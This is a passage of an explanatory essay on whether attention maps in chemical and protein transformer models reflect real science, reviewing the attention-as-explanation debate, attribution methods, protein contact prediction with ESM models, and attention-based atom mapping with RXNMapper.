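# Do attention maps show that a scientific AI model has learned real chemistry, biology or physics?

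## What attention maps are and what they are taken to show

An attention map is a table of numbers from inside a neural network, usually drawn as a heat map over the network's input. Many of the networks that chemists and biologists now use are transformers, the design behind large language models, and a transformer computes these tables whenever it makes a prediction. Researchers often publish figures that shade a few atoms in a molecule, or a few residues (the amino acids in a protein's chain), and say the model has learned to treat these parts as important. If a chemist would have picked the same parts, researchers also treat the figure as evidence that the model has learned some chemistry.

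Payne, Srouji and colleagues (2020) made an early claim of this kind in *BERT Learns (and Teaches) Chemistry*. They trained BERT, a transformer language model that Google released in 2018, on 250,000 molecules instead of sentences. The molecules were written as SMILES strings, which represent each molecule as a line of letters and symbols (ethanol is CCO). During training they hid 15% of the symbols and the model had to fill them in. Although the training data contained no chemical reactions, Payne and colleagues reported that the model's attention put more weight on functional groups, the small clusters of atoms where reactions tend to happen. Their main example was aspartate, which reacts with α-ketoglutarate. In the third layer of the network, the nitrogen group where the reaction takes place had higher attention weights on α-ketoglutarate than one of aspartate's carbons did. They also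 proposed attention pictures as a tool for chemists and students.

One result in the same paper fits this claim poorly. Payne and colleagues trained the model further, separately for each of three properties: drug-likeness, ease of synthesis, and a partition coefficient that they treated as solubility. The maps hardly differed between the three tasks, or from the maps before this extra training, except that a set of heads in layers 10 and 11 of the solubility model put weight on carbon chains. If the maps showed what each prediction was based on, they should differ more between the three properties. Payne and colleagues suggest some possible causes, including that the extra training barely changed the model.

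### How a transformer computes attention

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (for a SMILES string, roughly one per atom or symbol) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An attention head is a unit that updates these vectors by mixing them. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so gets three new vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. The names borrow from database lookup. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, so that they do not grow with d. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into attention weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Finally the head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and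 adds up the results. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The attention map is the softmax part alone. The formula then multiplies it by V, and V does not appear in the picture.

Different attention weights can produce the same output. Ethanol, written CCO, has three tokens. If a head updating the oxygen has scaled scores of 2.08, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 8, 1 and 1, so the weights are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If both carbons have the value vector (1, 0) and the oxygen has (0, 1), the output is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (0.9, 0.1). Weights of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) also give (0.9, 0.1), so every later layer receives the same numbers and the prediction must be the same. But the first heat map shades the carbon at the end of the molecule, the second shades the carbon that carries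 the alcohol group, and a chemist could plausibly explain either.

In a real transformer, the two carbons also carry information about their position, so their value vectors will seldom match exactly, but near matches have nearly the same effect. A large weight on a value vector close to zero also adds almost nothing to the sum. The weight determines how much of a vector enters the sum, but not what the vector contains or what later layers do with the sum.

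### From many heads to one picture

The BERT model that Payne and colleagues trained has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for every molecule. Their aspartate picture came from layer 3 and their carbon chains from layer 10. With that many maps, some will resemble chemistry by chance, so a map that someone picked after looking through the rest is weak evidence unless they say how they picked it.

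Researchers therefore often combine the maps. The simplest way is to average the heads of one layer, commonly the last. This ignores the earlier layers, where each token's vector has already picked up information from many other tokens. Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), is meant to track this mixing through all the layers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes the usual method. Rollout first averages the heads in each layer to get one table, Ā. It then replaces Ā with 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I, where I is the identity matrix, a table in which every token puts weight 1 on itself. Adding I accounts for the residual connection, which keeps the old content by adding each layer's output to the vector that came in. In the ethanol example, the oxygen's row (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) becomes (0.4, 0.05, 0.55). Finally,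 rollout multiplies the tables of all layers together to estimate how much each input token contributes to each final vector.

Rollout's half-and-half split is a convention, and the method still leaves out the value vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats "information flow" under rollout as a property of the rollout calculation, distinct from the exact evolution of the network's internal states. Rollout also gives the same map whichever class the model predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* notes, so it cannot show why a model classified a molecule as toxic rather than harmless.

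Hödl, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability Techniques for Chemical Language Models*, addressed that last problem with gradients. A gradient measures how much the prediction changes when some quantity inside the model changes slightly. For a transformer that predicts solubility, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the prediction with respect to it, set negative results to zero, and averaged the heads, so that heads with no bearing on the prediction drop out. Then, layer by layer, they multiplied the new layer's result by the relevance accumulated so far and added the product to that relevance. They shaded each atom by its final score. They chose solubility partly because chemists' intuitions about it could help validate the pictures.

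### Attribution methods

Hödl and colleagues' technique partly resembles a second family of tools, called attribution methods. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its contribution to a single prediction. The scores can be drawn over the input to form a saliency map, which looks just like an attention map.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is among the best known. It compares the input x with a reference input x′ that stands for "nothing there": a black image, say, or a text whose word vectors are all zero. (The literature calls x′ a baseline; "reference input" keeps it apart from baselines in the sense of simple rival methods.) The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, adds up the gradient for each feature along the way, and multiplies by how far that feature moved:

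IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the model's output, i labels a feature, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the whole difference in output between the input and the reference. This property is called completeness.

The meaning of attribution scores depends on the reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). One can think of x₁ and x₂ as the presence of two chemical groups that react only when both are there. With the reference (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns ½ to each group. With the reference (1, 0), where the first group is present from the start, it assigns 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases, and neither set of scores is wrong, because each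 explains the change from a different reference. A black image is a conventional reference for images, but there is no obvious equivalent for molecules.

SHAP is based on game theory. It adds the features one at a time, records how much the output changes with each addition, and averages over all possible orders. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, whose coefficients are the scores. Both methods need a rule for what it means to leave a feature out. Hödl and colleagues point out that there is no good rule for molecular strings, because deleting a symbol often leaves a string that describes no possible molecule. They compare this to judging the letters of a word by masking them at random.

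Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Attribution methods are designed to explain a prediction, unlike raw attention maps, but their output still needs checking. One check is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the map changes.

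### The dispute over attention as explanation

The argument about what attention maps show began among researchers working on language, and most of its experiments date from 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks, which process a text in order and update an internal state at each word. A single attention layer then weighted the words before the network produced its output. The tasks included sorting film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions.

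Jain and Wallace first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: gradients, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. On a scale where 0 means no agreement in ranking and 1 means perfect agreement, the agreement between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 on film reviews, and only 0.08 and 0.13 on the two classes of a newsgroup task. Next they randomly shuffled the attention weights of trained models, 100 times per text, and found that for many texts this hardly changed the output. Last, they searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from the originals but kept the output within 0.01 of its original value, and found them for many texts. In one negative review, the highest weight was on "waste". When they substituted weights that stressed "was", the model gave the same score of 0.01.

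Some of Jain and Wallace's results suggested the opposite. When the model diagnosed diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output considerably, probably because a few words are enough to indicate the diagnosis. And when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. They suspected that the recurrent network had weakened this agreement, because it mixes information from the whole review into the vector at "waste" before that vector reaches the attention layer. They also acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth.

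In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding test, asking only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the decision. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. In their main models, which weigh a document sentence by sentence, the top-weighted sentence usually mattered more than a random one. But for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, removing either one left the decision unchanged. They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision flipped. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order but clearly worse than ranking by gradients. In ten of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than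 the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients, which supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace with four tests:

- They froze the attention weights so that every word counted equally. On two news datasets the models did almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one, where 1 is perfect), so attention was doing little there and manipulating it could prove little.
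- They retrained the same model from eight different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which makes the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.
- They fed the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with equal weights. The attention had captured something about the words that another model could use.
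- They trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while moving their attention away from it. Jain and Wallace had altered weights one text at a time, with the rest of the model fixed, and this is a much harder feat.

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models on all four datasets with clearly different attention and equally good predictions. But the weights of such models were mostly poor guides for the simple network (0.503 on diabetes). They concluded that attention can offer an explanation without being the only one. Whether it does depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which matches what a person expects, or a faithful one, which correctly reports what the model relied on. They agreed that their results should make people cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

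I take the disagreement to be narrower than the titles suggest.

All three papers found that attention carries some information about which words matter, but none found that a single map proves what a model relied on. They all studied text classifiers with a simple form of attention, mostly on top of recurrent networks. Serrano and Smith noted that they had not tested the multi-headed attention used in transformers. The arithmetic in the ethanol example applies to any attention layer, but the size of the problem has to be measured separately for each transformer.

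### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use attention, when attribution methods exist for that purpose. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), judged the debate unlikely to end soon, and it has not ended. But most of the recent work is about what would count as a test.

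*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that looking at attention weights cannot establish cause, and that doing so requires intervening on the model. The usual intervention is ablation, which means switching off part of a model to see whether its output changes. The paper cites earlier experiments on transformers by Voita and colleagues, in which heads with high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important under ablation, while heads with lower average weights on rare words were essential for unusual inputs.

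Ablation also has weaknesses. *Learning to Explain* (2026) points out that removing words produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and that a network with redundant pathways can compensate for the loss, making an important part look unimportant. That paper responds by training a system to find attention patterns that match explanations written by people. This is a reasonable way to get plausible explanations, but it doesn't address faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead defines faithfulness more strictly. Under its definition, an attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs those interventions create. A thesis from November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still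 describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can measure it only through proxies that can disagree.

*Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (Lu, Li and Bian, October 2026) examined LatentChem, a model that generates ten internal vectors before it answers a question about a molecule. Its developers had presented these vectors as a hidden chain of reasoning. Lu and colleagues replaced them with the vectors from a different molecule. On six tasks that ask for an improved version of a molecule, the model kept between 94.5% and 103.3% of its score. Yet the vectors did contain chemical information. A simple statistical model could use them to predict properties such as the number of rings in the molecule, much more accurately than from the molecule's size alone. A model's internal vectors can therefore contain information that its answers hardly depend on. In related models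 that they trained themselves, Lu and colleagues also found that the internal vectors received slightly less attention when the model was about to produce a chemical word than at comparable points elsewhere. They labelled these differences descriptive and, citing Jain and Wallace, drew no causal conclusion from them.

### Three questions to keep apart

People who claim that a model "has learned chemistry" usually conflate three questions: whether the model predicts well, whether the explanation is faithful to the model, and whether nature works the way the explanation describes.

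Suppose chlorine appears mostly in the toxic molecules in a collection of toxic and harmless ones, because of how someone assembled it. A model trained on this collection could predict well on similar data simply by detecting chlorine, and a map that shaded the chlorine atoms would be faithful. But chlorine would not be what makes those molecules toxic, and the model would fail on a collection put together differently. A pattern that gives right answers without the mechanism of interest is called a shortcut, and a faithful map is valuable because it exposes the shortcut. Similarly, Serrano and Smith still consider a model interpretable when it gives a wrong answer, if there is a faithful account of what led to that answer.

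Now suppose another map of the same model shades the group of atoms that causes the toxicity. A toxicologist would find it convincing, but it would misrepresent how the model makes its prediction and hide the shortcut. Only an experiment on the model can tell it apart from one that has found the true mechanism, because both could produce the same map. Even a faithful map from an accurate model describes only the model, so a claim about molecules needs evidence from outside it.

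### AUROC and the need for a baseline

Many tests in later sections use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random true case above a random false one. If a model gives two toxic molecules scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones 0.6 and 0.1, the toxic molecule scores higher in three of the four possible toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The same measure works for explanations. The score is then the shading of each atom or residue, and the true cases are the atoms or residues in the known right answer.

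A number well above 0.5 can still mean little. Payne and colleagues tested what their BERT had learned by passing its atom representations to two standard networks that work on the graph of atoms and bonds. They used Tox21, a set of about 7,000 molecules with results from 12 toxicity tests. For comparison, they ran the same networks with other descriptions of the atoms.

| Description of each atom | AUROC, graph convolutional network | AUROC, graph attention network |
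|---|---|---|
| Standard chemical features | 0.815 | 0.826 |
| Standard features plus BERT | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| BERT only | 0.794 | 0.795 |
| Atomic number only | 0.790 | 0.788 |
| Random numbers | 0.678 | 0.673 |

The score of 0.794 is weaker evidence of learned chemistry than it looks, because labelling each atom with only its element gives 0.790. Training on 250,000 molecules added just 0.004 to the element-only score in one network and 0.007 in the other. Even random numbers reach 0.678, presumably because the networks still have the pattern of bonds to work with, so the realistic floor is far above 0.5. Payne and colleagues reasonably concluded that BERT's representations seem to hold a subset of what the standard features already capture.

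AUROC can also make a map look better than it is when true cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 candidate positions in a protein matter, and a map ranks all 10 just behind 100 wrong ones, each true position ranks above 890 of the 990 false ones. The AUROC is then 0.90, although the 100 most strongly shaded positions are all wrong. The right baseline for a map depends on the subject. In a protein, residues next to each other in the chain are close together in space, so a map that marked only neighbours would match part of the real structure even if the model had learned no biology.

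## Protein contacts: attention that matches known structures

Proteins suit this kind of test because laboratories have measured the three-dimensional structures of many thousands of them. Biologists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. A protein language model trains on these strings by filling in hidden letters, as Payne and colleagues' BERT did with molecules, and its training data contain no structures.

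A protein folds, so residues far apart in the chain can end up side by side. Two residues that are close together in the folded protein form a contact. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) counted two residues as a contact if they were within 8 ångströms (0.8 billionths of a metre) of each other and at least six positions apart in the chain. Because of the second condition, a map that marked only neighbours in the chain would score zero.

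### Contacts among the strong attention weights

Vig and colleagues made the first systematic comparison between attention and protein structure. They ran five trained models on 5,000 proteins and calculated, for each head, what percentage of attention weights above 0.3 connected two residues in contact. In TapeBert, a 12-layer model trained on 31 million protein sequences, the best head was in the last layer and scored 44.7%. The best heads of the other four models scored between 44.5% and 63.2%. Only 1.3% of all residue pairs in the data are contacts, so these scores are at least 34 times what randomly chosen pairs would give.

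They made a similar claim about binding sites, the residues where a protein attaches to other molecules. About 4.8% of residues are binding sites, but in four of the five models, some heads put roughly half of their strong weights on these residues. In the fifth model, the highest share for any head was 15.1%.

Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for the number of heads, which ranges from 144 to 768 per model, and the top ten heads of every model still exceeded the background frequency (p < 0.00001). They also tried two null models, versions of the same network that cannot have learned any biology, one with random parameters and the other trained on scrambled sequences. Neither produced an attention weight above 0.3, so neither could serve as a comparison. Instead, they took the trained models and shuffled each residue's attention weights among the positions, which keeps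 the sizes of the weights but randomizes which positions receive them.

These checks rule out luck, but random attention is a weak baseline. One TapeBert head put about half of its strong weights on binding sites, but it also put 83.2% of its strong weights on cysteine, an amino acid that makes up 1.3% of residues. Cysteines often hold metal ions in place, so a head that only found cysteines would hit many binding sites. Vig and colleagues did not compare this head with a rule that marks every cysteine. They described their analyses as "purely associative" and did not claim that attention explains the models' predictions.

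### Why contacts leave a trace in sequences

Suppose a positively charged lysine at position 12 touches a negatively charged glutamate at position 80, and their attraction helps hold the fold together. A mutation that makes position 12 negative would push the two apart and damage the protein. If position 80 then mutates to a positive residue, the attraction returns. Related proteins in different species therefore usually have opposite charges at these two positions. Biologists call such linked changes coevolution. A model predicting a hidden residue at position 80 can guess better if it uses the residue at position 12, and a transformer moves information between positions through attention. Vig and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason for the contact heads.

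Biologists were using coevolution to predict contacts long before protein language models existed. They line up a protein's relatives so that matching positions share a column, which gives a multiple sequence alignment, and look for columns that vary together. Simple correlation isn't enough, because if position 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 150, then 12 and 150 will also vary together without touching. A Potts model deals with this by fitting all pairs of positions at once. It gives each pair a 20 × 20 table of couplings, one number for every combination of amino acids, and can explain the correlation between 12 and 150 by the couplings each has with 80. Gremlin, a program that fits Potts models, was among the best methods that use no known structures, so it is a much harder baseline for attention to beat than shuffled weights.

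### Attention against the older method

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, compared Gremlin with ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters and 660 attention heads that reads one sequence at a time and needs no alignment. For each pair of residues, they took the attention weights from all 660 heads, averaged the two directions (residue 12 to residue 80 and 80 to 12), and subtracted the background attention that some residues have with every other. They then used logistic regression, which multiplies each head's value by a fitted number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of contact. A penalty pushed most of the multipliers to zero, leaving 102 heads in use. They fitted the regression on 20 proteins with known structures, without changing ESM-1b, and tested it on 14,842 other proteins.

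The usual measure is precision among the L highest-scoring pairs, where L is the length of the protein. For example, a protein of 100 residues has 2,926 pairs that are at least 24 positions apart, which is the usual definition of long range. If 120 of these pairs are contacts, random guessing would give a precision of 120/2,926, or about 4%. A method with 41 contacts among its 100 highest-scoring pairs has a precision of 41%. If 27 of its top 50 pairs are contacts, its precision at L/2 is 54%. Precision depends only on the top of the ranking, so it avoids the problem with AUROC when true cases are rare. But it can't always reach 100%. If the same protein had only 60 long-range contacts, no method could score above 60% at L.

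| Method | Precision among top L long-range pairs |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, alignments built from ESM-1b's training sequences | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, larger alignments | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of ten heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on one protein | 39.2% |
| ESM-1b, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 41.1% |
| TapeBert, regression fitted on 20 proteins | 11.2% |

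ESM-1b's attention beat Gremlin by almost ten points when both learned from the same sequences. When Gremlin used larger alignments, the lead was under two points, and ESM-1b did better on 55% of the proteins.

The information about contacts was already in the attention maps, so the regression did not have to learn it from the 20 structures. One piece of evidence is the result from a single head with no fitted multipliers. Another is the result with one training protein, although this depends heavily on which protein is chosen. Over 100 random choices, the average was 35.6%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Rao and colleagues also fitted the regression without any structures, using Gremlin's predictions as the right answers, and still got 39.9%.

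The last row of the table shows that TapeBert's attention gives a far worse contact map than Gremlin, although Vig and colleagues found that TapeBert's best head put 44.7% of its strong weights on contacts. A head can put about half of its few strong weights on contacts and still find only a small part of a protein's contacts. Vig and colleagues also counted shorter-range contacts, which are easier to find.

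Some of ESM-1b's errors were also informative. Most of its false contacts were within a few positions of a true one. In one protein, some contacts it wrongly predicted within a single chain actually occur between two copies of that chain, which bind together in nature.

### Reading contacts by changing the input

A regression on attention shows that a model contains information about contacts. It doesn't show that the model uses this information to fill in residues. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, came closer to that with a method that ignores attention, the categorical Jacobian. They change one residue at a time to each possible amino acid and record how the model's scores change everywhere else:

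J(i, a, j, b) = f(x with position i changed to a)[j, b] − f(x)[j, b]

Here x is the protein, and f(x)[j, b] is the model's score for amino acid b at position j. In the earlier example, changing position 12 from lysine to glutamate should raise the score for lysine at position 80. Each pair of positions gets 400 such numbers. Zhang and colleagues square them, add them up and take the square root, which leaves one score per pair, and then subtract the background as Rao and colleagues did. The same procedure returns a Potts model's couplings exactly, so the two kinds of model can be compared directly.

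They tested this on 1,431 proteins with the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b. The precision at L/2 was 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a simple coevolution model fitted to alignments. A contact predictor trained on ESM-2's attention maps using known structures reached 0.87. The absolute numbers are not comparable with Rao and colleagues' because Zhang and colleagues counted residues up to 10 ångströms apart as contacts. The results still show that ESM-2's prediction at one position depends on the residues that touch it.

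### Evolutionary statistics or the physics of folding

A model could predict contacts because it has learned the forces that fold a protein, or because it has memorised which residues tend to vary together. Zhang and colleagues tested isoforms, variant proteins that a cell makes when it leaves out part of a gene's message, because the two explanations lead to different predictions for them. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the helices that normally cover its water-avoiding core. With the core exposed, the rest of the protein is unlikely to hold its usual shape. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, still gave it nearly the same shape as in the complete protein, with a typical deviation of 0.81 ångströms. Results were similar across 18 isoforms, and AlphaFold2, which reads alignments and was trained on known structures, also kept the usual shape. It is very plausible that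 these predictions are wrong, but Zhang and colleagues had no laboratory structures of the isoforms to confirm it. ESM-2 also does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data, which suggests memorisation, since the number of relatives should not matter to a model that had learned physics.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how ESM-2 stores these statistics. The model might identify the protein's family and retrieve a contact map for the whole fold, or it might retrieve how particular short stretches pair up. They hid an entire protein except for two segments in contact, each 11 residues long, and uncovered the rest bit by bit. For segments whose centres were 15 positions apart, ESM-2 recovered the contacts in half of the pairs once about 16 residues next to each segment were visible. Uncovering residues at random was only about a third as effective. In a starch-binding protein,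 ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices with 13 neighbouring residues visible on each side, and the full contact with 14. They concluded that ESM-2 mainly looks up pairs of short sequence patterns, though they could not rule out that it also stores some whole folds.

A November 2026 test complicates the comparison with coevolution methods. In *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, Batra and Keluskar (2026) renamed the amino acids consistently across a whole protein family, so that, for example, every lysine became a tryptophan and every tryptophan a glycine. Columns that varied together still do so after the renaming, and a Potts model fitted to the renamed alignment returns the same contacts. ESM-2 with 650 million parameters kept only 1.5% of its original top L/2 contacts, on average over nine proteins. It kept 65.5% when the renaming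 only exchanged chemically similar amino acids. A contact predictor that reads ESM-2's attention failed in the same way.

One objection is that any model would struggle with renamed proteins, because they look like nothing in the training data. Batra and Keluskar reply that the sequences are about as unfamiliar to ESM-2 with six amino acids renamed as with twenty, yet its contacts keep getting worse. I find this only partly convincing, because the comparison with the Potts model is uneven. The Potts model is refitted to the renamed alignment, while ESM-2 has to use what it learned about the real amino acids. A Potts model that kept its old couplings would fail too. So the result counts against ESM-2 working out coevolution afresh from its input, but it fits well with Zhang and colleagues' view that the model stores statistics about particular sequence patterns. MSA Transformer's failure is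 harder to explain this way, because that model takes the renamed alignment as input and could in principle have found the covarying columns, but it kept only 14.7% of its contacts.

Either way, nothing in these experiments suggests that the models compute physical forces.

### Ten heads out of 660

In *Protein contacts are already in the attention* (June 2026), Thorstenson returned to attention maps with a simpler method than Rao and colleagues' regression. Thorstenson ranked all 660 heads of the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 by how precisely they predicted contacts in ten proteins with known structures, then averaged the maps of the best ten heads without fitting any multipliers. This method needs one run of the model per protein, whereas the categorical Jacobian needs about 19 runs per residue. On 200 proteins from Zhang and colleagues' collection, the averaged maps had a precision at L/2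 of 0.762, compared with 0.733 for the Jacobian.

Many of those 200 proteins, or close relatives, may have been in ESM-2's training data. Thorstenson therefore built a second test from 553 proteins whose structures became public after those data were collected. Only 56 of them had no close relative in a current version of the database that ESM-2 trained on, and 39 of those were long enough to use. Thorstenson used 10 of these proteins to choose the heads and the other 29 to test them. The ten heads scored 0.459 and the Jacobian 0.369. The best single head scored 0.396, but with so few proteins, its improvement on the Jacobian is not significant.

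Both methods lost between 30 and 36 points without the familiar proteins. Thorstenson treats this as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data had raised earlier results, since the new proteins may also be harder. The two tests also defined contacts slightly differently, measuring the 8 ångströms between different atoms. Even so, anyone who quotes a precision of 0.7 or 0.8 for these models should say which proteins were tested.

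The choice of heads matters more than how they are combined. A regression fitted on 50 proteins scored 0.457, almost the same as the plain average of ten heads, but the average of all 660 heads scored only 0.163. The method depends on labelled proteins, though it needs very few. In a separate test, three were usually enough to find nearly the same ten heads. Chemists have also used labelled data to choose a head that follows atoms through a reaction. Rao and colleagues' regression on Gremlin's predictions suggests that an older method can replace measured structures, but researchers still need some independent source of right answers to know which heads to choose.

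The method failed on ProGen2, a family of models that read proteins from left to right and predict the next residue, so each residue can only attend to those before it. In the larger of the two versions tested, the best head had a precision of 0.193 and the average of ten heads had 0.112. A variant of the Jacobian that tracks the model's internal vectors did even worse, at 0.056. The restriction on attention could be the cause, but the ProGen2 models also differ from the others in design and training data, so Thorstenson reports only an association between the restriction and the failure.

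### Whether the contact heads drive the predictions

The attention maps and the Jacobian find many of the same contacts, but this may be because both reflect information that is present in many parts of the network. The overlap therefore doesn't establish that the contact heads produce the dependence that the Jacobian measures, although Thorstenson comes close to saying that they do. When Thorstenson replaced all of ESM-2's internal vectors at a single layer with average ones, the Jacobian's precision fell from 0.733 to 0.681 at layer 32 and to 0.603 at layer 16. This suggests that the model builds up contact information over many layers, but it does not show what the ten heads contribute.

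To find out whether a model uses its contact heads, one has to switch them off and see whether it gets worse at filling in residues. Vig, Rao, Thorstenson and their colleagues did not do this. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) reports such a test for a much simpler task, predicting the amino acid methionine at the start of a protein, where most proteins have it. Switching off one head in layer 6 of the model under study destroyed this prediction for nearly every sequence, while switching off other heads had little effect. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) reports a preliminary result for contacts in the smallest ESM-2 model. Suppressing one internal feature changed the predicted contact probabilities, but that feature is a pattern in the model's internal vectors, not an attention head.

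The clearest claim that contact heads matter comes from *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B, a general chat model, to predict protein structures, letting every residue attend to every other. It reports that the trained model relies on a small set of contact-tracking heads to predict structures, and that these heads overlap with the ones that match repeated tokens in the original chat model. But this model was trained on known structures to predict structure, while ESM-2 was trained only to fill in missing letters in protein sequences, and its contact heads could matter much less for that task.

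## Atom mapping: attention used to follow atoms through a reaction

Atom mapping means working out which atom of the starting materials becomes which atom of the product. For example, ethyl acetate, an ester, reacts with water to give acetic acid and ethanol. One of the ester's two oxygens has a double bond to a carbon, and the other links that carbon to an ethyl group. The acid keeps the double-bonded oxygen, but its second oxygen could be either the ester's linking oxygen or the oxygen from the water. The formulas of the four molecules fit both answers. The second oxygen in fact comes from the water, because the linking oxygen leaves with the ethyl group as part of the ethanol.

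Chemists need atom maps because they show which bonds break and which form. Many programs that plan syntheses take their rules from mapped reactions, so errors in the maps produce wrong rules. Maps also help to trace materials. *CarAT* (Pajak, Walz and colleagues, 2025) uses them to calculate how much of the carbon in an industrial product comes from living rather than fossil sources.

Mapping a reaction by hand generally takes a chemist over a minute (Chen, An and colleagues, *Precise atom-to-atom mapping for organic reactions via human-in-the-loop machine learning*, 2024), and patent collections contain millions of reactions. A computer can't try every possible map for larger molecules, because ten carbon atoms alone can be matched in more than three million ways. Many programs therefore follow a principle from 1980 and choose the map that changes the fewest bonds. *MAPPA* (Zou, Nieto Faza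 and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds of reaction that violate this principle. The ester reaction can also mislead such a program, because patent collections usually record only the main product. If only the acid is recorded, the wrong map needs just one change (the linking oxygen separates from the ethyl group), while the right map needs one broken bond and one new one.

### From attention weights to a map

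Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions*, built an atom mapper called RXNMapper from attention weights. They removed any existing atom maps from 2.8 million patent reactions, each written as a line of SMILES with the starting materials first and the product last. Then they hid random symbols and trained a small transformer to fill them in. If the hidden symbol is an atom in the product, its counterpart in the starting materials is a useful clue. When the team inspected the attention maps, they found a head whose weights linked product atoms to these counterparts.

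An attention map does not yet assign each atom a single partner, so they wrote an algorithm to do that:

1. For each pair of a product atom and a starting atom, add the attention weights in both directions. Set the total to zero if the atoms are different elements.
2. Match the pair with the highest total, and set all other totals for these two atoms to zero.
3. Multiply by 90 every total that links a neighbour of the matched product atom to a neighbour of the matched starting atom.
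4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every product atom has a partner.

The rule about elements hardly improved the results, so the head must already have learned to link atoms of the same element. The multiplier is a stronger intervention, and it assumes that atoms keep their neighbours, which is true of most atoms in a reaction but false where bonds change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the total for the acid's second oxygen is 0.30 with the water's oxygen and 0.02 with the ester's linking oxygen. Attention alone would correctly pick the water's oxygen. But once the algorithm has matched the carbon next to the acid's oxygen, it multiplies 0.02 by 90 to get 1.8 and wrongly picks the linking oxygen. Because the multiplier can change the match, RXNMapper's accuracy does not measure attention alone.

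The atom map is itself the output here, so a chemist can mark it right or wrong without knowing whether it faithfully explains anything else the model does. In the dispute over text classifiers, researchers asked whether attention explained a separate output, the model's prediction. The network may barely use this head when it fills in hidden symbols, and only an ablation could settle that, but the maps would be just as useful either way.

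### Training without labels, choosing with them

Schwaller and colleagues described their approach as "completely unsupervised". They concluded that unannotated reactions contain all the information needed for a coherent set of mapping rules, which they called a grammar of organic chemistry. They also mapped the whole patent collection and published the 21,000 most common synthesis rules they extracted.

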